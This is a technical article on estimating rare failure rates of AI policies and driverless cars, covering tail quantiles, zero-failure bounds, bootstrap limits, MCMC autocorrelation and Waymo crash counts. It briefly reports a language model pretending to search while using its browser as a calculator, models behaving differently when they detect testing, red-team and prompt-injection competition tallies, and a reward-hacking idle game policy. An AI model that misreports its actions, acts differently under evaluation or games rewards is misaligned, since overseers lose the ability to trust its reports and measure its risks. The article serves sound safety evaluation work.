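# Estimating rare catastrophic outcomes of AI policies from limited, correlated samples

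## What is being estimated, and from what data

Tail-risk estimation for AI policies uses statistics to estimate how often a trained system's rarest failures will occur and how severe they will be, based on a test much smaller than the system's eventual use. Its tools come from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a dataset, and from rare-event simulation, which engineers developed to estimate small probabilities of failure. Researchers now apply both to robots, driving software and language models.

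Such tools are needed because tests use far fewer prompts than a model receives in deployment. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, imagine a chat model that will probably give in to a harmful request, but only on one prompt in every hundred million. A test of a million prompts would have about a 1 percent chance of including even one such prompt, while ten billion prompts in deployment would include roughly a hundred. A clean test result is therefore almost as likely for this model as for one that never fails. Real tests are often far smaller. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries and deployed traffic at billions of queries a day.

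### Policies, scores and quantiles

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a mapping from states to a probability distribution over actions. The definition also fits a chat model, with the prompt as the state and the response as the action, as in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026).

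Because a policy gives a distribution over actions, the same prompt can produce a refusal many times and then a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. When they always took the model's most probable next word, 1.6 percent of the requests got a harmful answer. When they drew 10,000 random responses to each request, 74 percent got at least one harmful answer. Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that the query, held fixed, makes a model show a given behaviour.

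A harm score is a number attached to one case, such as a prompt, a driving scenario or a whole run of an agent, and a higher number means a worse result. The elicitation probability can be a useful harm score because it varies even when nothing has gone wrong yet. A query with an elicitation probability of 1 in 100 will usually pass a single trial, but it is much closer to failure than a query at 1 in a billion. Other scores are cruder. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) counts the tokens (word fragments) in a response, since a model that produces more than 20,000 of them wastes computing power.

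Regret is a harm score for policies that pursue a reward. The value of a policy under a reward function R is the total reward it can expect to collect, usually with later rewards counting for less. Regret is the shortfall from the best available policy:

regret = value of the best policy under R − value of this policy under R.

If the best policy would earn 10 and the robot's policy earns 7, the regret is 3. The scale is arbitrary, because multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the regret by ten and leaves the best policy unchanged. Brown and Niekum, whose reward functions are weighted sums of features, fix the scale by requiring the absolute values of the weights to add up to 1.

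The α-quantile of a score is the lowest value that at least a fraction α of cases score at or below. In finance it is called value at risk. For rare events, it is easier to write Q(n) for the score that one case in n exceeds, so Q(1,000) is the 99.9 percent quantile. If the analyst instead fixes a score τ, perhaps the lowest that would count as a catastrophe, the exceedance probability is the share of cases that score above it. If that share is 1/n, then τ is Q(n). M is the number of cases in the test, and n is the number expected in deployment.

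### Three targets that are easy to confuse

An invented distribution shows the differences among Q(n), the worst score in n cases, and the chance of at least one failure. Suppose the cases are independent and P(score > x) = 10^(−x), so one case in ten scores above 1, one in a hundred above 2, and so on. If any score above 8 is a failure, the failure probability p is one in a hundred million.

The quantile is then Q(n) = log₁₀ n, a fixed number. The worst score among n cases is random, since another n cases would give a different worst score. It stays below x only if every score does, which has probability (1 − 10^(−x))^n, or very nearly exp(−n × 10^(−x)). The chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

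| Number of cases | Q(n) | Worst of n: median (and middle 90 percent) | Expected failures | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 6 | 6.16 (5.52 to 7.29) | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100 million | 8 | 8.16 (7.52 to 9.29) | 1 | 63% |
| 10 billion | 10 | 10.16 (9.52 to 11.29) | 100 | practically 100% |

At a hundred million cases, Q(n) lies exactly on the failure line, and the chance of a failure is 63 percent. This figure does not depend on the invented distribution, because for any continuous score, the worst of a large number n of independent cases exceeds Q(n) with probability of about 1 − 1/e. A developer who quotes Q(n) as "the worst case" will therefore be too optimistic more often than not. Schwarzer and Niekum still forecast Q(n) because it is a fixed quantity near the random maximum.

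The expected number of failures also differs from the probability of at least one failure. Angell and colleagues consider a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million probability of a harmful output, so it produces one harmful output a day on average. In a footnote, they treat the chance of at least one harmful output as roughly equal to this average. That approximation works only when the average is well below 1. Here the chance is 63 percent on any given day, and some days will have two or three harmful outputs.

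When the score is itself a probability, the three targets can lead to different conclusions about risk. Jones and colleagues call them worst-query risk (the highest elicitation probability among n queries), behaviour frequency (the share of queries above a chosen threshold) and aggregate risk (the chance that one response to each of n queries includes at least one failure). For elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the aggregate risk is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). In the example from Angell and colleagues, the worst-query risk is one in a million and no query crosses a threshold of 1 percent, but the aggregate risk is 63 percent. Which number matters depends on the harm. Aggregate risk is the relevant measure if a single set of weapon instructions is a disaster, while worst-query risk is more relevant if the worry is a reliable prompt that people can share.

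### Samples from a Markov chain

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws samples from a distribution that is too complicated to sample directly. A common version starts at some point, proposes a small random move, and accepts or rejects it by comparing how probable the old and new points are. If it rejects the move, it records the old point again. In the long run the recorded points follow the intended distribution, but each point is close to or the same as the one before it.

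Brown and Niekum run such a chain over reward functions. Their example is a hospital robot that has learned from demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed. Nobody has written down the demonstrator's goal, and many reward functions would explain the same movements. Their method uses Bayes' rule to give each reward function R a probability given the demonstrations D, P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) P(R), and assumes that the demonstrator chooses better actions more often than worse ones. They compute the robot's regret under every reward function in the chain. A chain of 10,000 draws yields 10,000 regrets for one policy, and the analyst reads the high quantiles from that list. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies the same procedure to a normalised regret.

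The probability in this list expresses uncertainty about what people want. If one draw in a thousand gives a regret above 5, the analyst believes there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the policy is that bad, not that one patient in a thousand will suffer. Only one reward function is true, and it is the same for every patient. If it is the one in that draw, the policy falls short across the whole deployment, so the formula for at least one failure in n independent cases does not apply.

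The probabilities in a chain over scenarios are closer to ordinary frequencies. Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, tested a car approaching a pedestrian, a lunar lander, and a neural network that balances a pendulum. In the car scenario, the chain moves through possible sensor errors and pedestrian movements, each with a known probability, and targets the combinations that end in a collision. This shows what the failures look like and which are more likely, but it does not by itself show how often the car fails, because the target distribution contains only failures. Eshra and colleagues, who run chains over prompts for language models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, recover the overall probability of failure by approaching the failures in stages and multiplying the stages' probabilities.

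### Red-team runs

Red teaming means attacking a system, by hand or with a program, to make it misbehave. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early public collection of 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models by 324 paid workers, who rated their own success from 0 to 4. Later collections are larger. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts by almost 2,000 participants, with more than 62,000 successes against 22 models.

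Turning such counts into a rate requires deciding what one case is. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a competition in which 464 people held 271,588 chats with 13 models, submitted 67,634 of them for judging and succeeded 8,648 times. That is 12.8 percent of submissions but 3.2 percent of chats. The lower figure is hard to interpret because participants chose which chats to submit after seeing the response, and the organisers judged only those. Ganguli and colleagues' design raises a similar problem, because their workers saw two responses at each turn and picked the more harmful one, which doubled their opportunities to catch a failure.

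Neither rate estimates how often ordinary users will encounter failures, because red-teamers look for failures and change their approach as they learn what works. Their runs are good evidence that a failure exists and of how much effort a determined person needs to produce it.

### Autocorrelation

Autocorrelation is the tendency of values in a sequence to resemble the values shortly before them. Consider twelve invented regrets in the order in which a chain produced them:

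1, 1, 2, 2, 1, 1, 6, 7, 7, 6, 1, 1

and the same twelve numbers after a shuffle:

7, 6, 1, 1, 2, 1, 7, 1, 1, 6, 2, 1.

Both lists have a mean of 3 and four values above 5. We can measure how closely neighbouring values resemble each other by subtracting the mean from every value, multiplying each difference by the next one, adding up the products, and dividing by the sum of the squared differences. The result is 45/76, or 0.59, for the chain and −5/76, or −0.07, for the shuffled list, which is close to no correlation.

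The mean and the histogram don't show this difference, but it changes how much information the four high values provide. In the chain they are consecutive, because the sampler entered a region of high regret once, stayed for four steps and left. If it had stopped after six draws, the analyst would have seen nothing above 2. The estimate that a third of draws exceed 5 therefore depends on one visit to that region, and a second chain might visit it three times or not at all. Shuffling a real chain would hide the correlation between draws without adding information. Statisticians express the loss of information as an effective sample size, the number of independent draws that would estimate a stated quantity equally well.

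Red-team runs are correlated for a different reason. Their order may matter little, but runs by the same person or from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. In Ganguli and colleagues' data, about 50 workers produced roughly 80 percent of the attacks.

### Three difficulties

Samples contain few extreme observations. In a million independent cases from the invented distribution, on average about ten score above 5, one above 6 and 0.01 above 8. Any statement about failures must then extend a pattern from milder scores, and the pattern may not hold. Even a sample from the right source can miss a whole kind of input. Schwarzer and Niekum built a grid navigation task in which about 0.15 percent of the layouts contain many traps. A test of 96 layouts contains 0.15 of these on average, and a deployment of 1,920 contains about three. More cases help, but measuring rare behaviour takes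 a great many. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying past conversations with a new model, using about 1.3 million conversations in total, and still gives 1 in 200,000 messages as the lowest rate the method could be expected to measure.

When neighbouring draws in a chain are alike, the number of draws overstates the evidence. Long chains can be quick to generate. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, generated 100,000 reward functions in five minutes on a laptop. A chain can also miss entire regions. Delecki and colleagues illustrate this with a bell curve on which failure means landing more than 5 units from the centre on either side. A single chain may sample only the left-hand or only the right-hand failures and still look steady. They therefore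 ran 10 chains from different starting points for the pendulum and 20 for the car. The equivalent for red teaming is to recruit more attackers with different methods, which is worth more than extra attempts by the same people.

The sample may differ from deployment. Jones and colleagues rightly separate this problem from scale, since a larger sample from the wrong source makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct it. Eshra and colleagues generated prompts with the help of a small auxiliary model. When they changed the auxiliary model, the estimated probability that Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 would exceed 20,000 tokens fell from 0.545 to 0.0093. The problem remains even with realistic prompts. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, forecast that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of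 every 100,000 turns, but after release the rate was 35.2. They trace most of that 21-fold error to differences between the simulated and the real software environment. A model may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested, and traditional tests are easy to spot. A detector based on GPT-5.2 classified about 99 to 100 percent of transcripts from such tests as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations.

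## What a plain count or sample quantile can show

An analyst can learn little from M test scores about events much rarer than one in M, even if the scores are independent draws from the right source. Any error in that case comes from the sample size alone, and correlation between the draws would usually add to it.

### The sample quantile

The scores sorted from lowest to highest, x(1) ≤ x(2) ≤ … ≤ x(M), are called order statistics. The sample's α-quantile is x(k), where k is αM rounded up to a whole number. With 1,000 draws, the estimate of Q(100) is x(990), which has ten draws above it, and the estimate of Q(1,000) is x(999), the second-largest score.

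For Q(10,000), αM is 999.9, which rounds up to 1,000, so the estimate is the largest score in the sample. The estimates of Q(1 million) and Q(1 billion) are also that score. Some software interpolates between neighbouring order statistics, but the result still cannot exceed x(M).

This estimate of Q(10,000) is usually too low. For any continuous distribution, each draw falls below the true value with probability 0.9999, so all 1,000 do so with probability 0.9999^1000, or about 0.90. In the other 10% or so of samples, the estimate is too high, and the analyst cannot tell from the sample whether the estimate is too high or too low. In the invented distribution used earlier, where P(score > x) = 10^(−x), the true Q(10,000) is 4, but the largest of 1,000 draws has a median of 3.16, and about one case in 1,400 exceeds that score.

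### Standard error in the tail

For a quantile well inside a large sample, the standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the truth) is approximately

standard error ≈ √(α(1 − α)/M) ÷ f(q),

where q is the true quantile and f(q) is the density there, meaning the share of cases per unit of score. The square root is the standard error of the proportion of draws that fall below q. Dividing by the density converts an error in that proportion into an error in the score. Where scores are dense, a small step along the scale passes many cases, so a slightly wrong proportion barely moves the estimate. Where they are sparse, the same mistake moves it a long way.

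The square root shrinks towards the tail, but the density shrinks faster. With 10,000 draws, the formula gives these results for the invented distribution and for a heavier-tailed one in which P(score > x) = 1/x² for x above 1:

| Quantile | Draws expected above it | Lighter tail: true value (standard error) | Heavier tail: true value (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5,000 | 0.30 (0.004) | 1.41 (0.007) |
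| Q(100) | 100 | 2 (0.04) | 10 (0.5) |
| Q(1,000) | 10 | 3 (0.14) | 31.6 (5.0) |

Between the median and Q(1,000), the standard error grows about 30-fold for the lighter tail and about 700-fold for the heavier one. The formula no longer applies at Q(10,000), because it requires the number of draws above the quantile to roughly follow a bell curve, and the expected number there is one. In practice, an analyst also has to estimate f(q) from the part of the sample with the fewest draws.

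### Bounds that need no tail model

An analyst can avoid the density altogether by counting. Suppose a test of M draws contains no failures. If the failure probability is p, a clean result has probability (1 − p)^M. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p that would make a clean result only 5 percent likely:

(1 − p)^M = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/M) ≈ −ln(0.05)/M ≈ 3/M.

A thousand clean draws therefore put an upper bound of about 0.3 percent on the failure probability. The 95 percent confidence level means that if p were above the bound, fewer than one test in twenty would come out clean. It is not the probability that this system lies below the bound, which would also depend on the analyst's prior beliefs. The bound rises to 4.74/M with one failure in the test, 6.30/M with two, and 7.75/M with three.

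This bound works well for repeated responses to a fixed prompt, because they are independent when the model samples each one afresh. In Angell and colleagues' experiment, about a quarter of the harmful requests got no harmful answer in 10,000 responses. For any one of those requests, the bound on the elicitation probability is 3 in 10,000, so if a million users sent it, they could still receive up to 300 harmful answers in total.

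The bound is valid but often far above the true failure rate. For the chat model that fails on one prompt in a hundred million, a test of a million prompts with no failures gives a bound of three in a million. At that rate, ten billion prompts would produce 30,000 failures, while the expected number is 100. To bring the bound down to the true rate, the developer would need to test 300 million prompts without a failure.

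The same reasoning gives an upper bound on a quantile. The largest of M draws lies below the α-quantile only if every draw does, which has probability at most α^M. When α^M is 0.05 or less, the sample maximum is therefore a 95 percent upper confidence bound on the quantile, whatever the shape of the distribution. This takes at least ln(0.05)/ln(α) draws, rounded up, which is 59 for the 95 percent quantile, 299 for the 99 percent, 2,995 for the 99.9 percent and 29,956 for the 99.99 percent quantile, Q(10,000).

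With a larger sample, a lower-ranked score can serve as the bound, which makes the bound tighter. With 93 draws, the second-largest score bounds the 95 percent quantile. With 1,000 draws, the fifth-largest score bounds Q(100), and the eleventh-largest is the point estimate. Bounding Q(n) this way always takes about 3n draws or more. With fewer draws, the analyst has to assume something about the shape of the tail.

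### The bootstrap

The bootstrap is a popular way to put an error bar on an estimate without a formula. The analyst draws M values from the sample with replacement, recalculates the estimate, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results is used to estimate how much the estimate would vary across fresh samples. This works for many averages and central quantiles, but it fails for the maximum.

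Each draw from the sample misses its largest value with probability 1 − 1/M, so all M draws miss it with probability (1 − 1/M)^M, which is close to 1/e, or 0.37. About 63 percent of resamples therefore have the same maximum as the original sample. In another 23 percent, the maximum is the original second-largest value, and in about 9 percent it is the third-largest. No resample can exceed the original maximum, but a fresh sample of the same size has an even chance of doing so, because the largest of all 2M scores is equally likely to fall in either sample.

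A bootstrap interval for the worst score thus ends at the worst score already seen. So does an interval for Q(10,000) from 1,000 draws, since the estimate is the sample maximum. Collecting more data does not fix this, because the share of resamples that contain the sample maximum approaches 63 percent, not zero, as M grows. Resampling far fewer than M values at a time makes the method valid in theory, but the result then describes the maximum of a smaller sample, and the analyst needs a tail model to scale it up.

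### The average harm

Some decisions, such as setting an insurance premium, depend on the average harm per case. The sample mean is unbiased, meaning its average over many repeated samples equals the true mean, but it can still be too low in most samples. Suppose one case in 10,000 does $1 million of damage and the rest do none. The true mean is $100 per case, but the sample mean is zero in about 90 percent of samples of 1,000 cases and at least $1,000 in the rest.

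Heavy-tailed harms, whose probability falls only as a power of their size, behave in much the same way. If P(harm > h) = h^(−1.25) for h above 1, the true mean is 5. The largest of 1,000 draws has a median of 337. Fewer than one case in 1,400 exceeds 337, but these cases contribute 23 percent of the true mean. Half of all samples of this size contain none of them, and those samples have an expected mean of about 3.8. For a tail that falls as h^(−a), with a between 1 and 2, the share of large samples whose mean is too low approaches 1/a, which is 80 percent here. The usual standard error does little to reveal this error, because the missing extreme values would have raised the standard deviation as well as the mean.

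Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb applied this reasoning to two thousand years of war deaths in *On the Statistical Properties and Tail Risk of Violent Conflicts* (2016). They fitted a tail to the casualty figures, capped it at the world's population, and calculated the mean from the fit. For large wars, this mean was considerably higher than the plain average of the recorded figures. Their method replaces an estimate that is usually too low with one whose accuracy depends on the fitted tail.

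### Deaths per mile driven

Driverless cars are a useful test of these formulas because their mileage and crash records are public. In 2016, when Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles, Kalra and Paddock asked in the RAND report *Driving to Safety* how far such cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. They treat each mile as an independent trial with probability R of no failure. M miles without a failure then demonstrate reliability R with confidence C = 1 − R^M, so M = ln(1 − C)/ln(R). The same formula gave the earlier figures of 59, 299 and 2,995 draws.

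American roads had 32,719 deaths in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. With C at 95 percent,

M = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − 1.09 × 10^(−8)) ≈ 2.996/(1.09 × 10^(−8)) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent would take much longer. The 95 percent margin on a count of x events is about 1.96/√x of the count, so the analyst needs (1.96/0.2)², or 96, deaths. At the human death rate, the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to produce that many.

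Ten years later, Waymo, the successor to Google's fleet, has nearly covered the shorter distance of 275 million miles. It puts its total at 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that, by the company's calculation, its cars had 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes over this distance than comparable human drivers and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. But driving another four million miles would not pass Kalra and Paddock's test, because their 275 million miles must be free of deaths and Waymo cars had been in at least two fatal crashes by then.

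One of these deaths happened in San Francisco on 19 January 2025. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* reports that a human-driven SUV hit an empty Waymo stopped at a red light, and the car behind it, at high speed. The pile-up involved six cars and killed one person. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Waymo involved in deadly Tempe crash, PD says* reports the other death, in Tempe, Arizona, on 14 September 2025. Waymo's filing with the federal road-safety regulator, *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025), describes a car slowing to turn right and yielding to a pedestrian. A motorcycle struck its rear corner, the rider fell, and a passing car hit him. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) describes a third death, in Dallas in August 2026, after the period the mileage covers.

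The zero-failure bound therefore does not apply to fatal crashes. If the two were the only ones, the estimated rate is 0.74 per 100 million miles and the 95 percent upper bound is 6.30/271.3 million, or 2.3 per 100 million. A fleet as deadly as American drivers in 2013 would average about three deaths over this distance, and would have two or fewer 43 percent of the time. The count is compatible with a fleet much safer than human drivers and with one somewhat more dangerous. Waymo does not report fatal crashes as a separate category, because it has not driven enough miles to find a statistically significant difference. At its pace in the first half of 2026, about 17 million miles a month, it would take more than 40 years to reach 8.8 billion miles.

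The human figure includes deaths regardless of which driver was at fault, so it would be unfair to compare it with a count of only the deaths that Waymo's software caused. An analyst might argue that the software caused neither death, which would return the count to zero and give a bound of 1.1 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human figure. Fault is also hard to assign. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (Understanding AI, 2026) covers 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, based on Waymo's own accounts. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. In another, a Waymo had stopped in a freeway lane, and an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Nothing touched the Waymo, and Waymo leaves crashes without contact out of its comparison to match how police record human crashes. An analyst should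 decide which events to include before looking at the count, because adding or removing one event changes the bound a great deal when the total is two.

The unit of counting matters too. Kalra and Paddock's 1.09 is a number of people killed, while the Waymo figure is a number of crashes involving a Waymo car. According to Waymo's page, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, since most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A company that compares its own count of crashed vehicles with the national crash rate will look much worse than it is.

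For serious injuries, the plain count is enough to show that Waymo's crash rate is below the human benchmark. Waymo's percentages imply three crashes with a serious injury or death, where the benchmark predicts 58. The upper bound for a count of three is 7.75 crashes in 271.3 million miles, or 0.03 per million miles, which is less than a seventh of the benchmark rate of 0.21. A count becomes informative once the rate it is meant to rule out would have produced dozens of events.

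Waymo has less data for each individual city. It reports a 100 percent reduction in these crashes for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, which means it counted none there. The zero-failure bound does apply to these cities, though Waymo marks a case as unknown if it could not get the police report in time.

| Area | Miles driven (millions) | 95% upper bound (crashes per million miles) | Human benchmark (crashes per million miles) |
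|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The same 100 percent figure is strong evidence in Los Angeles, marginal in Austin and weak in Atlanta. In Atlanta, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 15 percent chance of a clean record.

All these bounds assume that the cars and their surroundings stay the same. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, points out that Kalra and Paddock's inference depends on this assumption. In Sataua's article, Bryan Reimer of MIT similarly objects that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so today's cars may differ from those that drove many of the miles. Waymo replies that most of the miles are recent and that it evaluates each new release separately before using it. Waymo could also analyse each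 release's miles separately, but the smaller counts would give wider bounds.

Changes in where the cars drive are harder to account for. The company's comparison covers surface streets, and the company began carrying passengers on California freeways only in November 2025. A year later, Sataua reports, the state barred its driverless cars from freeways after three of them entered a construction closure near Burlingame and another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt, but city-street driving could not have shown how often this happens on freeways, however many miles the cars covered. The three cars at Burlingame also made the same mistake at the same closure on the same day, so counting them as three independent failures would overstate the evidence about the rate.

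## How much an MCMC chain says about the tail of regret

Inferring reward functions from demonstrations, as in the hospital-robot example, is called inverse reinforcement learning. Researchers bound a high quantile of regret by sorting the regrets from an MCMC chain over these reward functions and counting down from the top, as they would with independent samples. Whether the bound holds depends on how many independent samples the chain is equivalent to, which can be a small fraction of its length.

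### From a chain to a bound

Brown and Niekum assume that a demonstrator in state s chooses action a with probability

P(a | s, R) = e^(cQ(s,a)) ÷ Σ e^(cQ(s,b)),

where the sum runs over every available action b, and Q(s,a) is the total reward, under R, of taking action a and acting optimally afterwards. The constant c expresses trust in the demonstrator. At c = 0 the choices are random, and at a very high c they are almost always the best ones. Multiplying these probabilities over all the demonstrated actions gives P(D | R). Each step of the chain has to solve the planning problem again to find Q for the proposed reward weights.

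In their grid-navigation experiments, the chain ran for 10,000 steps. Brown and Niekum discarded the first 100 as burn-in (early steps that may still reflect the arbitrary starting point) and kept every 20th step after that to reduce autocorrelation, which left N = 495 regrets. Their 95 percent upper bound on the α-quantile is the regret at rank

k = Nα + 1.645√(Nα(1 − α)) − ½, rounded up.

The first term is the quantile's position in the sorted list, and the second raises that position to allow for sampling error. This is the order-statistic bound for independent draws, with a normal approximation in place of the exact binomial count. For the 95 percent quantile it gives the 478th-smallest of the 495 regrets (the exact count gives the 479th), and for the 99 percent quantile it gives the second-largest. For the 99.9 percent quantile it gives the 496th, which does not exist because there are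 only 495 regrets.

The formula treats the 495 regrets as independent. If they carried only as much information as 100 independent draws, the confidence in the 478th would fall from about 94 percent to about 76 percent.

Brown and Niekum tested the bound on 200 random grids with eight types of terrain, each with a hidden penalty. They knew the true penalties, so they could check the bound against the true regret. For policies from an existing learning algorithm, the bound on the 95 percent quantile covered the true regret 98 percent of the time, and the bound on the 99 percent quantile always did. An older theoretical bound would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to be as tight as theirs was with one.

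The test favoured the method because the true rewards were drawn from the chain's prior and the demonstrations were perfect. Its 200 worlds are also too few to check bounds far into the tail. A 99.9 percent bound should miss once in a thousand worlds, but one that missed five times as often would still have more than a one-in-three chance of not missing in 200 worlds.

In a driving simulator, the method received one collision-free demonstration of 100 steps and three policies to rank. Its bound on the 95 percent quantile of regret was 0.85 for a careful policy that preferred the right lane, 1.09 for one that ignored other cars, and 2.44 for one that tried to hit them. A worst-case bound needs no chain, because it uses whichever reward function makes the policy look worst, however implausible. It ranked the careful policy last because that policy's lane choices differed more from the demonstration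 than the other policies' collisions did.

### Preferences and later uses

Brown and colleagues made the chain much faster by inferring reward from preferences between whole demonstrations instead of from individual actions. In their model, run j is preferred to run i with probability e^(R(j)) ÷ (e^(R(i)) + e^(R(j))), where R(i) is the total reward of run i. No step of the chain requires solving a planning problem, so the method works on Atari video games. They ran 200,000 steps, discarded the first 5,000 and kept every 20th, leaving 9,750 draws. They bounded a policy's return, its total reward, from below instead of bounding its regret from above, and took the 5 percent quantile straight from the sorted draws, with no allowance for sampling error. If the 9,750 draws were independent, that omission would hardly matter, because the true level of the quantile would be within about half a percentage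 point of 5 percent.

The bound detected one kind of reward hacking, in which a policy scores well on a learned reward without doing the task. In Beam Rider, a policy that never pressed a button survived until the emulator stopped it and scored zero. Its average predicted return was still 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of four trained players. The 5 percent quantile of predicted return was −1,557 for the idle policy and 31.5 for that trained player, so a small share of plausible reward functions was enough to expose the problem.

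In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Trinh, Chen and Brown have a robot ask for demonstrations until the bound falls below a chosen threshold. They divide the robot's regret by that of a random policy, so 0 means optimal and 1 means no better than random. In a study with 11 people and a threshold of 0.3, the robot stopped after seeing demonstrations in about a quarter of the possible states.

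This procedure checks the bound after every demonstration and stops the first time the check passes. Each check reruns the chain and has its own sampling error, so the procedure can stop too early if one chain happens to underestimate the regret. The 95 percent confidence applies to a single check, and the chance of at least one mistaken pass across all the checks is higher than the chance for one check.

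Other researchers use the chain to choose the next demonstration. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) looks for demonstrations that would lower the regret quantile, while *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) looks for those that would reveal most about the reward function. These aims can conflict because some differences between reward functions don't affect which policy is best.

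MCMC also becomes slow when the reward has many parameters. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids the chain by fitting an approximate distribution to the optimal Q-values. This removes the correlation between draws, but taking more draws would not correct an error in the tail of the approximation.

### Effective sample size

The effective sample size (ESS) follows from the variance of an average. Take N draws of a quantity with variance s², and let ρₜ be the correlation between draws t steps apart. The variance of their average is the sum of all N² covariances divided by N². Of these, N pair a draw with itself and contribute s² each, and 2(N − t) pair draws that are t steps apart and contribute s²ρₜ each. Adding them up gives

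variance of the average = (s²/N) × [1 + 2 Σ (1 − t/N) ρₜ].

In a long chain, the correlations fade before t becomes a noticeable fraction of N, and the bracket approaches τ = 1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + …), the integrated autocorrelation time. An average of ESS independent draws has variance s²/ESS. Setting the two equal gives

ESS = N/τ = N ÷ (1 + 2 Σ ρₜ).

If the correlation between draws is multiplied by a constant φ for each extra step between them, τ is (1 + φ)/(1 − φ). With φ = 0.9, 19 steps of the chain give as much information as one independent draw. The twelve invented regrets in the first section had a correlation of 0.59 between neighbours. If the correlation fell in the same proportion with each further step, the twelve would be equivalent to about three independent draws.

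Estimated correlations at long lags are mostly noise, and adding thousands of them makes the estimate of the sum unreliable. *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues, 2019) adds the estimated correlations in pairs and stops when a pair's sum is no longer positive.

A chain's ESS depends on the quantity being estimated, because each quantity has its own autocorrelations. For a quantile of regret, the relevant autocorrelations are those of an indicator that equals 1 when regret is above that level and 0 otherwise. The average of this indicator is the proportion of draws above the level, and errors in that proportion produce errors in the sample quantile. A chain may move quickly through ordinary reward functions but linger in a small region of high regret, which gives it a high ESS for the mean but a low one for the tail. Vehtari and colleagues report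 that estimates of tail quantiles are often less efficient than those of the mean or median.

### The error of a quantile

Doss, Flegal and colleagues (2018), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Estimation of Quantiles*, prove the corresponding limit theorem. Let q be the true α-quantile, q̂ the sample quantile from N steps, and f(q) the density of regret at q. As N grows,

√N (q̂ − q) → Normal(0, σ²(q)/f(q)²),

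where σ²(q) is the variance of the indicator plus twice the sum of its covariances at all lags. That equals α(1 − α)τ, so the standard error is √(α(1 − α)/ESS) ÷ f(q). This is the formula for independent draws with ESS in place of the sample size.

The theorem requires the density to be continuous and positive at q, and the chain to be polynomially ergodic of order m > 1. The second condition means that the gap between the distribution of the chain's nth step and the target distribution shrinks at least as fast as n^(−m), apart from a factor that depends on the starting point. Doss and colleagues note that this condition is much weaker than the usual theorem for a mean requires. It can still be hard to prove for a particular chain.

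The variance of the quantile is the variance of the proportion divided by f², where f is the density at the quantile. The 2019 preprint by Vehtari and colleagues omits the square, which gives the wrong units. For example, if P(score > x) = 10^(−x), the density at the 99.9 percent quantile is 0.0023, so omitting the square would make the standard error about 21 times too small. The error does not affect their conclusion that the quantile and the proportion have the same ESS.

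Doss and colleagues estimate σ² by batch means. They cut the chain into batches of equal length, compute the share of draws in each batch at or below q̂, and multiply the variance of those shares by the batch length. If the batches are long enough to be nearly independent, this variance includes the effect of the correlations between draws. They estimate f(q) with a smoothed histogram.

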